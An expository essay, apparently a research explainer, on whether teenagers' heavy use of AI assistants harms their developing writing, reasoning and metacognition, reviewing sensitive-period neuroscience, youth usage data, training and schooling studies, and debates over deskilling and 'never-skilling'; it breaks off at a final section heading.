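# AI assistants and the development of writing, reasoning and metacognition in adolescence

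## What the question is and the terms it needs

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that can answer questions, explain, write and solve problems. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and within four years most American teenagers were using AI assistants for schoolwork while still learning to write an argument, reason through a problem and judge how much they know. The question is whether heavy use affects them differently from adults and, if so, by what mechanism. Adolescence here means roughly ages 10 to 19.

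Suppose a 14-year-old girl and a 40-year-old man each ask an assistant for a 600-word argumentative essay on whether cities should ban cars from their centres. Both get a competent draft in under a minute and submit it nearly unchanged, she to her English teacher and he to the editor of a residents' newsletter.

Suppose a man who has written arguments for twenty years asks an AI assistant to write one about cars. He loses an hour's practice at something he can already do, and perhaps a clearer idea of what he thinks about cars. If he hands over every such task for years, he may get rusty. But he can still read the draft and notice that its last paragraph contradicts its opening.

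The girl's teacher set the essay about cars because pupils learn to find a claim, answer the objection to it and order their reasons by trying to do these things. The teacher does not need the essay itself. If an assistant drafts it, the girl may miss that learning and the chance to discover that she cannot do these things yet. She also has less experience to judge the draft by.

The girl and the man differ in their experience with argument as well as in age. A 40-year-old who never learned to write an argument is more like the girl than the man, and a 14-year-old who debates every weekend is more like the man. The worry is about a habit that lasts for years, because a single essay won't decide the outcome for either of them.

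### Critical and sensitive periods

People who share that worry often call the teenage years a "critical period" for the brain. In neuroscience, the term strictly means a window outside which a given experience can no longer produce normal development of an ability. During a sensitive period, experience has a stronger effect than at other ages, but learning is still possible later.

The standard example is early blindness. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel deprived kittens of sight in one eye at different ages and for varying lengths of time. When an animal loses the use of one eye early in life, neurons in its visual cortex stop responding to that eye. *CNS critical periods* reports that this change persists after the eye reopens. The same deprivation later in life has a weaker effect or none. Babies with cataracts, which cloud the lens, are affected similarly. According to *An electrophysiological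 biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients*, each extra week without clear sight in the first three or four months causes a marked and lasting reduction in the sharpness of vision after surgery, whereas a period of blindness might do very little harm to an adult's visual system.

A period is critical because its effects are permanent, whereas changes during a sensitive period can still be revised later. In *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025) argue that closure, and the permanence that follows it, is the only defining feature of a critical period in the visual cortex, since the cortex also learns from experience before the window supposedly opens. Gorzek and Trachtenberg use language to illustrate the difference between the two kinds of period. People learn new languages well into adulthood, but someone who never heard certain speech sounds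 early in life permanently loses the ability to tell them apart. Researchers use the terms more loosely than this, and *Shifting Developmental Trajectories During Critical Periods of Brain Formation* notes that scientists have yet to agree on what separates them.

If learning to write essays like the girl's had a "critical period", someone who reached 20 without learning to build an argument could never learn to do it normally. The scientific claim about teenagers is much weaker. *The relationship between pubertal hormones and brain plasticity* says only that sensitive phases for cognitive development "may also occur" in later childhood and adolescence. Any deprivation is also less complete, because a teenager with an assistant still reads, argues with friends and sits exams, while a kitten with one eye shut gets no useful input through that eye. Whether adolescence is even a sensitive period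 for reasoning remains an open question.

Research on vision also gives a reason not to talk about the plasticity of "the brain" in general. *Motion perception*, a review of how children come to see movement, reports that deprivation can damage the ability to read letters on an eye chart until at least age 10. Yet children who had clear sight for only their first four to eight months later judged the overall direction of a moving pattern normally. In *Multiple sensitive periods in human visual development*, Lewis and Maurer studied children treated for cataracts and found that even sharpness of vision alone has separate periods for normal development, damage from deprivation, and recovery, each with its own timing. If these periods differ for something as basic as eyesight, evidence that teenagers learn quickly would not by itself show that they are easily harmed, or that the harm lasts.

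### Offloading, metacognition and learning that lasts

Cognitive offloading is the use of a physical action or external tool to reduce the mental work a task requires. Writing a shopping list and using a calculator are both examples. Most offloading is harmless, and much of it is sensible. Outsourcing is a narrower kind of offloading, in which a student takes the tool's answer in place of her own attempt at a task meant to teach her. A student who asks an assistant to write her essay is outsourcing. If she wrote the essay and then asked the assistant to check the spelling, she would be offloading some of the work but would still have worked out the argument herself.

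Metacognition means monitoring one's own knowledge and thinking, and using what one notices to decide what to do next. A writer uses it when she notices that she cannot say why her second reason supports her claim, and goes back to her notes. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) describes metacognition as planning, monitoring and evaluating, and points out that students can hand these tasks to AI too, for instance by having a chatbot compare a draft with the marking criteria. Deciding whether to ask for help is itself a metacognitive judgement, so the people with the least practice at metacognition are the least equipped to know when to do without the assistant.

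Writing a good essay on one occasion is weak evidence that a student has learned anything. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer. Performance is what a teacher can observe and measure during practice or straight afterwards, and it can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to learning. Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as keeping knowledge and skills over weeks, months and years, and transfer as applying them in situations unlike those in which they were practised.

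Learning and performance can each improve without the other. In a 1930 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Some rats found food at the end every time, some never did, and some found it only from day 11. Until then, the last group made about as many errors as the rats that never found food. Once they found food, their errors fell immediately to about the level of the rats that had always found it. They had been learning the maze all along, although their performance had not shown it.

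Students can also perform well without learning much that lasts. Practising one thing repeatedly in a single block usually improves performance during the session, but spreading the practice out usually does more for long-term learning. A student who crams the night before a test can do well on it and later remember almost nothing. Soderstrom and Bjork add that the conditions that produce the most errors during practice are often the ones that produce the most learning. Learners tend to take smooth practice as a sign that they are learning, and may come to prefer the less effective way of studying because it feels better.

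An assistant widens the gap between performance and learning more than cramming can. A student who crams earns her score with what she knows, if only for a day, but with an assistant some of the score is due to the tool. Yan and colleagues give an example of researchers overlooking this. A meta-analysis of 69 studies on how ChatGPT and similar tools affect "student learning" reported that academic performance rose by about 0.7 of a standard deviation, a large effect by the standards of education research. Yan and colleagues think that figure probably reflects immediate success at the task. Settling whether students learned would require measuring their unaided performance, meaning what they can do on a test without the tool, ideally some weeks later and on an unfamiliar problem.

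### How much young people use AI

The best direct measurements of use come from *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026). It analysed records from 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17 whose parents had installed Aura, a commercial monitoring app, between September 2024 and April 2025. About a third of the sample had used a generative AI app, including 20% of those aged 10 to 12, 42% of those aged 13 and 14, and 50% of those aged 15 to 17. Among users, the median was 0.18 minutes a day, or about eleven seconds, while a few heavy users raised the mean to 2.37 minutes. The paper's summary puts the heaviest users above 40 minutes a day, but its detailed results give over 30 minutes for users three standard deviations above the mean, and over 40 only on weekend days. The heaviest user averaged nearly three hours a day.

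Eleven seconds a day seems very little given how many students say in surveys that they use AI. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. According to K-12 Dive, the survey found that the share using AI for homework rose between May and December 2025 from 49% to 63% among high-school students and from 30% to 46% among middle-school students. College students' use held roughly steady over the same months, and the figure for all students reached 62%, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). College students must therefore still have been more likely to use it than the younger groups. Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026) found that 70% of Americans aged 13 to 17 were using AI for schoolwork by May 2026.

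Much of the conflict between the studies comes from differences in what they counted. A student who asks AI for help once a month answers "yes" to a survey but adds almost nothing to a daily average. The logs agree with surveys from the same period on how many adolescents use AI at all. Maheux and colleagues cite one such poll, in which 51% of 13- to 18-year-olds reported using chatbots.

Much of the rest has to do with devices. The monitoring software recorded typing in apps on children's mobile devices, with some network data added for ChatGPT. It missed anything a child did in a web browser or said aloud, and Maheux and colleagues suspect that homework is more common in the browser. Much use also happens on devices that parents don't control. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, 44% of those who used AI did so on a school computer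 or tablet. That survey counted the AI summaries in search results as AI, which raises its totals. The monitoring records also stop in April 2025, before the rise that RAND measured, and they come from families who paid to supervise their children's phones. Maheux and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low, which seems right.

Surveys are not a good guide to minutes of use. *Passively sensing smartphone use in teens* compared teenagers' reports of their daily phone time with records from software on their phones. The teenagers reported an average of 185 minutes, and the software recorded 298.

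Even accurately logged minutes are a poor measure of how much schoolwork a chatbot replaces. A student can type "write me 600 words on banning cars from city centres" in about eleven seconds and avoid perhaps two hours of work, while forty minutes of questions about a proof the student is struggling with might replace none. Long sessions can also have nothing to do with schoolwork. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using the same monitoring app, found that young people typed the most words on days of violent or sexual role-play. Using the chatbot as a tool, including for homework, was far more common, but the users with the most minutes may not be the ones who outsource the most essays.

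"Heavy use" can therefore mean at least two things: many minutes a day or a large share of tasks. In the Aura records, anyone above half an hour a day was an extreme case. Half an hour was ordinary for the adults in *AI Tool Use Among Osteopathic Medical Students*, a small diary study, who reported between 29 and 41 minutes of AI use a day, or 16 to 24% of their study time. For share of tasks, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, in which 10% of Americans aged 13 to 17 did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some, 23% a little, and 45% none.

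The share of tasks is the better measure for a question about learning, though "help" still covers too many kinds of use. Among the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork in Common Sense Media's May 2026 survey, 43% had it check an answer they had already worked out, and 25% used an answer from it unchanged. That 25% is about one in six of all teenagers. Neither Pew's question nor Common Sense Media's measures how often they do this or for which assignments.

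### Three claims to test

"AI is worse for teenagers than for adults" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

Adolescents may be more exposed than adults. On this claim, an hour with an assistant has the same effect on anyone, but teenagers more often use assistants for tasks that matter for learning. The man's newsletter article was a job to finish, whereas most of what a 14-year-old writes in a week is practice, so she loses more practice if both outsource the same share of their writing. Testing this claim would require knowing what people use assistants for and what they would otherwise have done themselves.

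Adolescents may be more affected than adults by the same use of an assistant. If so, after both groups did the same exercises with the same assistant and then lost access to it, the adolescents' unaided performance, or their judgement of their own ability, would be further behind that of peers their age who had practised without it than the adults' would be. This result would not show the cause. The younger brain might respond more strongly to what it does or does not practise, or the adolescents might have started with less skill. If the cause were less skill, adult beginners would be just as vulnerable, and a warning based on age would miss many of the people who need it.

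Or they may be less able to recover after the habit stops, so that even with ordinary teaching the missing skill develops slowly or never fully. A true critical period would be the most extreme case. This claim does not follow from either of the other two, and the opposite could easily be true. A 14-year-old who outsources her essays for a year might lose far more than the man does and still make it up sooner because, unlike him, she has several more years of teachers who will set her essays.

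## Whether adolescence is a sensitive period for reasoning

If a 14-year-old loses more than a 40-year-old from having an AI assistant write her essays for a year, one possible reason is that she is in a sensitive period for reasoning. Neuroscientists can describe in some detail how such periods open and close in the visual systems of animals, but they know much less about whether human reasoning has a similar period.

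### How a window opens and closes

Brains store experience in at least two ways. In experience-expectant plasticity, the brain grows more synapses, the connections between nerve cells, than it will keep, and experience determines which ones remain. This process stores information that nearly every member of a species encounters, such as the edges and patterns in any visual scene. In experience-dependent plasticity, which also occurs in adults, the brain forms new synapses in response to what only some individuals encounter, such as the layout of a particular town or the vocabulary of a trade.

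A developmental window that closes makes most sense when the experience is universal, as with the light and patterns that every sighted infant sees soon after birth. Most people in history never wrote an argumentative essay, and their brains developed normally. Learning to write an argument is therefore probably experience-dependent, and a fixed window for it would be surprising. Reasoning is harder to classify, because everyone grows up having to work out causes and answer objections, though not in the form that schools teach. Experience-expectant and experience-dependent plasticity probably also overlap, so the distinction can't settle whether adolescence is a sensitive period for reasoning.

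The best-understood sensitive periods, in the sensory cortex of animals, depend on the balance between nerve cells that excite their neighbours and cells that inhibit them. The inhibitory cells signal with a chemical called GABA, and the most important ones here are parvalbumin interneurons. Zhang, Larsen and colleagues (2024) describe the sequence in *In vivo whole-cortex marker of excitation-inhibition ratio indexes cortical maturation*. As these interneurons mature, they suppress background activity, so signals caused by the outside world stand out more clearly. Because of them, signals must also reach a cell closer together in time to strengthen a connection. Synapses that are active together then grow stronger, while the brain removes many of the others through synaptic pruning. Later, myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds signals along nerve fibres, seems to make further rewiring harder.

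Animal experiments support this sequence in sensory cortex. Zhang and colleagues consider it unclear whether the same mechanism operates in humans, and whether it extends to the association cortex, which combines information from the senses and from memory. Planning and reasoning depend heavily on the prefrontal cortex, which is part of the association cortex.

The human prefrontal cortex matures late. According to *The relationship between pubertal hormones and brain plasticity*, its grey matter grows until middle childhood and then shrinks during adolescence, while the wiring between frontal and parietal regions develops especially fast between the ages of 10 and 15. Researchers usually attribute these changes to synaptic pruning and myelination, but scans of living people can't show which synapses were lost or whether practice determined the loss. *The connecting brain in context*, a 2024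 review, describes a pattern of brain activity that animal studies link to plasticity. This activity declines from childhood onwards in sensory and motor areas but keeps rising in the prefrontal cortex until mid-adolescence. The timing fits a sensitive period in adolescence, but it would also fit a prefrontal cortex that matures later than other regions without being any more open to experience.

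Zhang and colleagues looked for the inhibitory step in people. They used a mathematical model to estimate the ratio of excitation to inhibition from brain scans, and checked the estimate on 45 people who had taken alprazolam, a sedative that strengthens GABA signalling. As expected, the estimated ratio was lower on the drug than on a placebo in all 68 brain regions, and the difference was statistically significant in 67. In a large sample of young people from Philadelphia, the ratio declined with age, and those with a lower ratio did better on cognitive tests, most clearly when the lower ratio was in association cortex. But a lower ratio also went with better scores among 7-year-olds in Singapore, so the link is not specific to adolescence. The study also did not vary the children's experience, so it shows that inhibition matures but not that this opens a sensitive period.

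The strongest evidence for a sensitive period outside the senses comes from mice. *Mature parvalbumin interneuron function in prefrontal cortex requires activity* reports an experiment that suppressed parvalbumin interneurons in the prefrontal cortex of juvenile and adolescent mice. As adults, the mice adapted their behaviour less flexibly. Suppressing the same cells temporarily in adulthood had no lasting effect. *Adolescent Thalamoprefrontal Inhibition Leads to Changes in Intrinsic Prefrontal Network Connectivity* reports a similar experiment, which suppressed input to the prefrontal cortex from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, between 20 and 35 days after birth. At 90 days, the mice were still worse at shifting their attention when the rule for finding a reward changed. According to the paper, other ages might be vulnerable too.

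In the interneuron experiment, activating the same cells in adulthood restored the lost flexibility. *Prefrontal cortex development and its implications in mental illness* describes a similar recovery after the thalamus was suppressed. The harm persisted without intervention but could be reversed, so these were sensitive periods rather than critical ones. The manipulations in these experiments were also far more drastic than anything an AI assistant does. The mouse experiments make it plausible that timing matters for prefrontal circuits, but they don't show whether missing practice at one skill has a similar effect.

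### Training different ages on the same puzzles

A more direct test is to give people of different ages the same practice and compare how much they gain. *The relationship between pubertal hormones and brain plasticity* argues that if adolescence is a time of heightened plasticity, adolescents should gain more than both children and adults. If puberty instead helps to end sensitive periods, they should gain less than children, and either about as much as adults or somewhat more.

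Knoll, Fuhrmann and colleagues (2016), in *A Window of Opportunity for Cognitive Training in Adolescence*, tried this with 663 people aged 11 to 33. (The abstract gives 633, but the group sizes add up to 663.) They sorted the adolescents, who came from 16 schools in and around London, into three equal groups aged roughly 11 to 13, 13 to 15 and 16 to 18, and put 105 adults in a fourth. They then assigned each person at random to one of three kinds of training.

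Some trainees practised relational reasoning. They saw a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last shape missing, worked out how colour, size, shape and position changed across the grid, and chose the missing piece from several options. IQ tests often include puzzles like these. Other trainees judged which of two colours had more dots, or whether two faces were identical. Training took place online for up to 20 days, at most 12 minutes a day, and became harder as the trainee improved. Everyone took all the tests before training, then three to seven weeks and three to nine months after it ended.

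All four age groups improved at the reasoning puzzles and were still better at the final test. But the 16- to 18-year-olds and the adults improved more than the 11- to 13-year-olds and the 13- to 15-year-olds. The two younger groups did not differ significantly from each other, and neither did the two older groups. In the dot task, only the two older groups improved, and that result weakened when Knoll and colleagues adjusted for differences in how they had run the tests. Face training had no reliable effect at any age.

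The 11- to 13-year-olds gained less than people up to 20 years older, which counts against the idea that younger brains simply learn more from practice. The results also don't show that practice becomes less effective after adolescence, though the paper's title might suggest it, because the adults did not gain less than the older adolescents. Practice at these puzzles seems to become more effective at around 16, and the study doesn't show when, if ever, that effectiveness declines. Taken at face value, the results imply that a 17-year-old or a 30-year-old would lose more by missing an hour of practice than a 12-year-old would.

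Knoll and colleagues offer several explanations for the age difference. The prefrontal cortex might stay highly plastic, or become more so, late in development. Older trainees might also use better strategies. For example, a 17-year-old may check colour first and then shape in every puzzle, while a 12-year-old starts afresh each time. This would be a difference in skill and might have little to do with plasticity. The adults were also volunteers, earned more for taking part and trained on more days. But the pattern remained when Knoll and colleagues left the adults out, and the adolescents had taken part as whole school classes, so pay and volunteering cannot explain the gap between younger and older teenagers.

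The study included nobody under 11, so it cannot rule out that 8-year-olds would have gained more than any group tested. The gains were also narrow. Training on the puzzles did not help people repeat a string of digits backwards, a common test of working memory, and Knoll and colleagues did not test whether it helped with arguments or schoolwork.

Results for other abilities conflict. *The relationship between pubertal hormones and brain plasticity* tabulates eight sets of results, including Knoll's. In one study, 10- to 12-year-olds and 13- to 15-year-olds gained equally from practising a way to memorise Malay words, and both gained more than adults. In another, adults in their early twenties gained more than 9- to 12-year-olds from learning to remember words by linking them to places. In a third, children aged 7 to 12 improved more at switching between tasks than older participants did.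 None of the eight showed adolescents gaining more than both children and adults, but only two compared all three groups.

### Students who dropped mathematics

Training studies add practice, whereas an assistant that does a student's work takes it away. The closest parallel in this literature is a study of students in England who stopped learning mathematics. Students there can drop the subject at 16 while they take A-levels, the courses that lead to university. Zacharopoulos, Sella and Cohen Kadosh (2021), in *The impact of a lack of mathematical education on brain development*, tested 87 A-level students aged 16 to 18, of whom 49 were still studying mathematics and 38 had dropped it.

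The researchers used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, a scan that estimates the amount of a chemical in a small block of brain tissue. They measured GABA and glutamate, the brain's main excitatory chemical, in two regions that are active during arithmetic, the left middle frontal gyrus (part of the prefrontal cortex) and a region further back, in the parietal cortex. Students who had dropped mathematics tended to have less GABA in the middle frontal gyrus. None of the other three measurements distinguished the groups. The GABA difference remained after the researchers accounted for mathematics scores and mathematics anxiety. GABA did not distinguish students who had dropped physics, chemistry or biology.

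About 19 months later, 39 of the students retook the mathematics tests. Those who initially had more GABA in the middle frontal gyrus did better at mathematical reasoning, even after the researchers controlled for earlier scores and whether each student was studying mathematics. GABA did not predict scores in written arithmetic. Zacharopoulos and colleagues suggest this is because both groups had already mastered arithmetic, whereas their reasoning scores could still improve.

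The students who dropped mathematics might have had less GABA before they stopped. To check, Zacharopoulos and colleagues recruited 42 younger pupils, aged about 14, who were all still learning mathematics. Half planned to continue with it at A-level and half planned to stop. Among the 36 pupils with usable data, GABA did not distinguish the two groups, and the estimated difference was slightly in the opposite direction from the one in the older students. This makes a prior difference less likely, but 36 pupils are too few to rule out a moderate one, and nobody scanned the same students before and after they gave up mathematics.

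Self-selection is the larger problem. The younger pupils who planned to stop mathematics already scored more than a standard deviation below the others on both mathematics tests, so dropping the subject cannot have created that gap. They may also have differed in how much they liked solving problems, what they did outside school, or how their brains would mature between 14 and 17. Adjusting for test scores removes only the differences that the tests capture. The study also included no adults, so even if giving up mathematics lowered the pupils' GABA, the same might happen to a 40-year-old who stopped using mathematics.

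### When executive function matures, and what schooling adds

Executive function is a set of abilities for controlling one's own thinking, such as holding information in mind, suppressing a first response and switching between tasks. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35 and 17 different tasks. Performance improved quickly between the ages of 10 and 15 and slowly between 15 and 18. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.14 of a standard deviation a year from 10 to 15, but by only 0.02 a year from 18 to 20. On these tasks at least, people reached adult levels between 18 and 20, well before 25, the age that some theories give.

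A rising curve shows that an ability is still developing, but not that practice has more effect during that time. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues found the fastest growth between ages 10 and 15, yet in Knoll's experiment, trainees under 16 gained the least from reasoning practice. This mismatch gives some reason to doubt that practice has more effect while an ability is rising, but it is only suggestive because the studies used different tasks.

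Schooling provides much more practice than 20 short sessions on a computer. In *How much does education improve intelligence?* (2018), Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets with more than 600,000 participants and estimated that each additional year of education raises intelligence scores by about one to five IQ points. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (2022), Judd, Sauce and Klingberg studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved working memory and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, as well as knowledge.

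Adolescents clearly benefit too. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a Norwegian reform that lengthened compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. Among more than 100,000 men who took an intelligence test for military service at 19, each extra year of schooling raised scores by about 3.7 points.

Whether adolescents benefit more than other age groups is harder to tell. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's estimates come from three kinds of study:

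| Study design | Who is compared | IQ points per extra year | Average age at final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-age cutoff | Children born just before and just after the date that decides when they start school | 5.2 | 10 |
| Policy change | People who left school before and after a law lengthened compulsory education | 2.1 | 48 |
| Control for earlier intelligence | People with similar early scores who stayed in education for different lengths of time | 1.2 | 63 |

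The table doesn't establish that younger pupils gain more, because the cutoff studies tested children while they were still at school, often on subjects they were learning there, and the other studies mostly tested people decades after they had left. The lowest figure also includes some of the advantage of people who were abler to begin with, because childhood tests measure ability imperfectly. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, reanalysed one of these datasets with a correction for measurement error and put the effect of higher education at only 0.4 points a year.

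A fairer comparison uses only the policy changes, which affected pupils at ages from 7.5 to 19. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's model gives a gain of 1.8 points for an extra year of schooling at the youngest of these ages and 2.2 points at the oldest, a difference that is not statistically significant. But the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is compatible with the benefit shrinking by 0.4 points, or growing by 0.5, for each year later that the extra schooling came. Most of the reforms also affected teenagers, so there are few reforms at other ages to compare them with. The reforms do not support the idea that extra schooling helps more at younger ages, but they cannot rule it out.

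*No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* (Judd and Kievit, 2025) compared brain scans of people born just before and just after the cutoff date for a 1972 law that raised the school-leaving age in Britain from 15 to 16. The scans, taken about 46 years after the extra year of school, showed no difference in brain size, cortical thickness or the condition of the white matter. Only about 10% of the sample had stayed at school because of the law, so the study could have missed a modest effect, and it did not scan anyone at 17. Yet in Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's data, the test-score gains from such laws showed no significant decline in people tested as late as 71. Schooling can apparently raise test scores for decades without changing anything that an ordinary scan detects, so brain scans are a poor way to judge whether a teenager's reasoning has suffered.

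### What a sensitive-period finding would need

A convincing case that adolescence is a sensitive period for reasoning would need several things:

- **The same experience at different ages, assigned by chance.** Knoll and colleagues did this with added practice. Zacharopoulos and colleagues studied lost practice, but the students chose it and were all about the same age.
- **A stronger response in adolescents than in both children and adults.** Knoll's older adolescents gained no more than the adults, and the experiment had no younger children.
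- **A way to separate age from skill.** Older trainees may have had better strategies, and Knoll's design could not tell these apart from greater plasticity.
- **Effects that last and spread.** The reasoning gains lasted for months, but nobody checked whether they carried over to other kinds of reasoning.
- **For harm, a larger or longer-lasting deficit than the same loss causes at other ages, after an equal chance to catch up.** The mouse experiments come closest to this, and they involved silencing brain cells.

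The available evidence on reasoning is incomplete, but it counts mildly against the idea that the youngest adolescents are the most sensitive to practice. There is no good evidence in humans of a sensitive period that closes at the end of the teens. The schooling studies do show that intelligence scores can still rise in adolescence.

The case for a sensitive period is weaker for writing and metacognition. None of the eight results in *The relationship between pubertal hormones and brain plasticity* came from training people to write or to judge their own knowledge. Writing also draws on vocabulary and subject knowledge, which people acquire for decades, so a single sensitive period for the whole skill seems unlikely. Metacognition keeps improving into the teens, but so do many abilities with no known sensitive period. For both skills, the argument relies mainly on the late growth of the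 prefrontal cortex and an analogy with mice.

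## Losing a skill and never acquiring it

A 14-year-old who has an AI assistant write her essays has less skill to fall back on than a 40-year-old who does the same. Some writers on AI and children make the stronger claim that she may never acquire the skills involved, whereas the adult can recover any he loses.

### What an hour of practice does

Suppose the girl writes her essay about banning cars herself. She has to come up with a claim and reasons for it, and people usually remember material better when they have produced it than when they have only read it. She also has to recall things such as what her teacher said about answering objections, and each successful attempt makes the next one easier. When her teacher points out that her second reason repeats the first, she can work out how she made that mistake. After thirty essays, parts of the job become automatic. She no longer has to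 think about how to start a paragraph, so she can pay more attention to whether the argument is good.

If the assistant writes a student's essay, she produces nothing herself and recalls very little from memory. The teacher's comments correct the assistant's mistakes instead of hers. Her writing skills don't become automatic either, because that takes many repetitions of the steps she skipped. She can still learn something by studying the draft. Even if she writes first and asks only for criticism, she loses the chance to fix a weak paragraph if the assistant rewrites it for her.

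Trainee doctors face a similar choice when they list the possible causes of a patient's symptoms. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) uses the example of chest pain. Only 5.1% of more than 42 million American emergency visits for chest pain ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, so a trainee has to think of many other explanations. If AI always writes the first list, the trainee practises comparing explanations but not coming up with them. In a Guardian article covered by a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and Joseph Sakran, a surgeon, argue that trainees used to produce incomplete lists and learn, sometimes with embarrassment, from what they had missed.

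Which step the help replaces may therefore matter more than how often someone asks for it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found, in an experiment with logic puzzles, that short-term improvement depended less on how often people requested AI help than on whether they kept reasoning for themselves.

### When beginners need more help

Psychologists call methods such as spaced practice and self-testing "desirable difficulties", because the extra effort helps the learning last. Lin and Al-Hada (2026), in *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning*, apply the idea to AI. They hypothesize that students with unrestricted access to AI on demanding tasks will hand in better assignments but do worse later on unfamiliar problems without it. They distinguish occasional, deliberate offloading from routine offloading that the student barely monitors.

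A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. If a student has never seen anyone answer an objection, spending two hours alone with a blank page may mainly make her hate essays. She would probably learn more from a good example with an explanation of how it works.

Research on the "expertise reversal effect" supports this. Guidance that helps beginners can become useless or even harmful as they learn more. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* describes experiments in which readers who knew little about a topic understood a text better when it included more explanation, while knowledgeable readers did better with a sparser version. A common explanation is that working memory can hold only a few things at once. The added text saves beginners from having to hold too many new ideas in mind, but experts have to process it without learning anything from it.

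A meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, learners with little prior knowledge did about half a standard deviation better with a lot of support than with little. Among learners with a lot of prior knowledge, strong support lowered results by 0.43 of a standard deviation. The effect was smaller in languages and the humanities, so it may apply less to essays than to algebra.

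Not every study fits the pattern. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* cites research in which worked examples of mathematical argument were particularly effective for students who already knew more. Even the benefit of attempting an answer may depend on prior knowledge. An earlier study found that trainee teachers with degrees learned concepts better by trying to classify examples than by observing them. *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation* got a different result with mostly first-year undergraduates, and suggests that these students may have known too little to benefit in the same way.

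An assistant that withheld help from every 14-year-old would therefore probably hold many of them back. But the support in such experiments usually consists of explanations or worked examples that learners study before trying a problem themselves, which is very different from getting a finished essay to submit.

Age is also a poor guide to who needs support. Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that "expertise" in this effect means knowledge of a narrow task. A girl who debates every weekend may need no help with objections but a lot of help with comparing two poems. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* makes the same point about doctors, who may need little support with one type of case and much more with another.

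### Foreclosure, stunting and never-skilling

Timothy Cook, an elementary school teacher in Jordan who writes a column for Psychology Today, calls the danger to children "cognitive foreclosure". Actionable Futurist's *AI Is Thinking For Our Kids* (2026) summarises his view that adults face the atrophy of skills they already have, while children may never develop them. In an account of an interview with Cook, Actionable Futurist compares the adult's skill to a muscle that weakens but can recover, and says a child is "foreclosing a developmental pathway that may never form".

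The interview account gives two reasons for thinking that a skill not learned in adolescence may never form. One is a 2025 study by Michael Gerlich that linked reliance on AI to weaker critical thinking, with the worst effects at ages 17 to 25. The other is that the prefrontal cortex is not fully developed until 25. Neither shows that the skill cannot form later. The study's correlation could also arise because people who find critical thinking hard may rely on AI more. And if the prefrontal cortex is still developing at 20, a teenager might have more time to catch up.

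Cook's stronger point, according to the notes for his interview on the podcast Digitally Curious, is that a child knows too little to check what an AI tells her. But the same is true of an adult beginner.

Rebecca Winthrop, who leads a task force on AI and education at the Brookings Institution, prefers the term "cognitive stunting". In Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026), she argues that "offloading" is the wrong word for children because they do not yet have the skill they are handing over. She also rejects "decline", since children who use AI are still gaining abilities. She likens this to physical stunting, which doctors detect by comparing a child's height with norms for that age, and she wants researchers to explore similar monitoring for thinking.

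The comparison to stunting is useful because a stunted child still grows. Similarly, the girl may write better at 15 than at 14 and still be well behind where she would have been with more practice. But physical growth stops when the bones mature, and nobody has shown that reasoning has a similar end point. Winthrop's evidence that AI can weaken thinking does not show that the damage lasts.

In the medical literature, *AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as losing a skill through disuse and never-skilling as failing to develop it because AI did the work during training. It adds mis-skilling, in which the learner absorbs AI's mistakes. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) call the failure to develop a skill "upskilling inhibition".

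Losing a skill (deskilling) is easier to detect than never acquiring it (never-skilling), because a doctor's results get worse, while a trainee who has always used AI has no earlier results to compare. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists who had worked with AI for 12 weeks. When they worked without it, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, was 21% lower than before. *AI as Teammate* found no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees, and *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) reports that the few relevant studies conflict. In one of them, radiology residents who had examined X-rays with AI made fewer errors.

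Most doctors learn to diagnose in their twenties, so the medical version of the worry is about beginners and does not depend on anything special about young brains. Never learning a skill is sometimes harmless. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the technology can handle many of those complications. An assistant may similarly take over much of the drafting at work, but teenagers will still have to decide which arguments to believe.

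### Relearning and learning late

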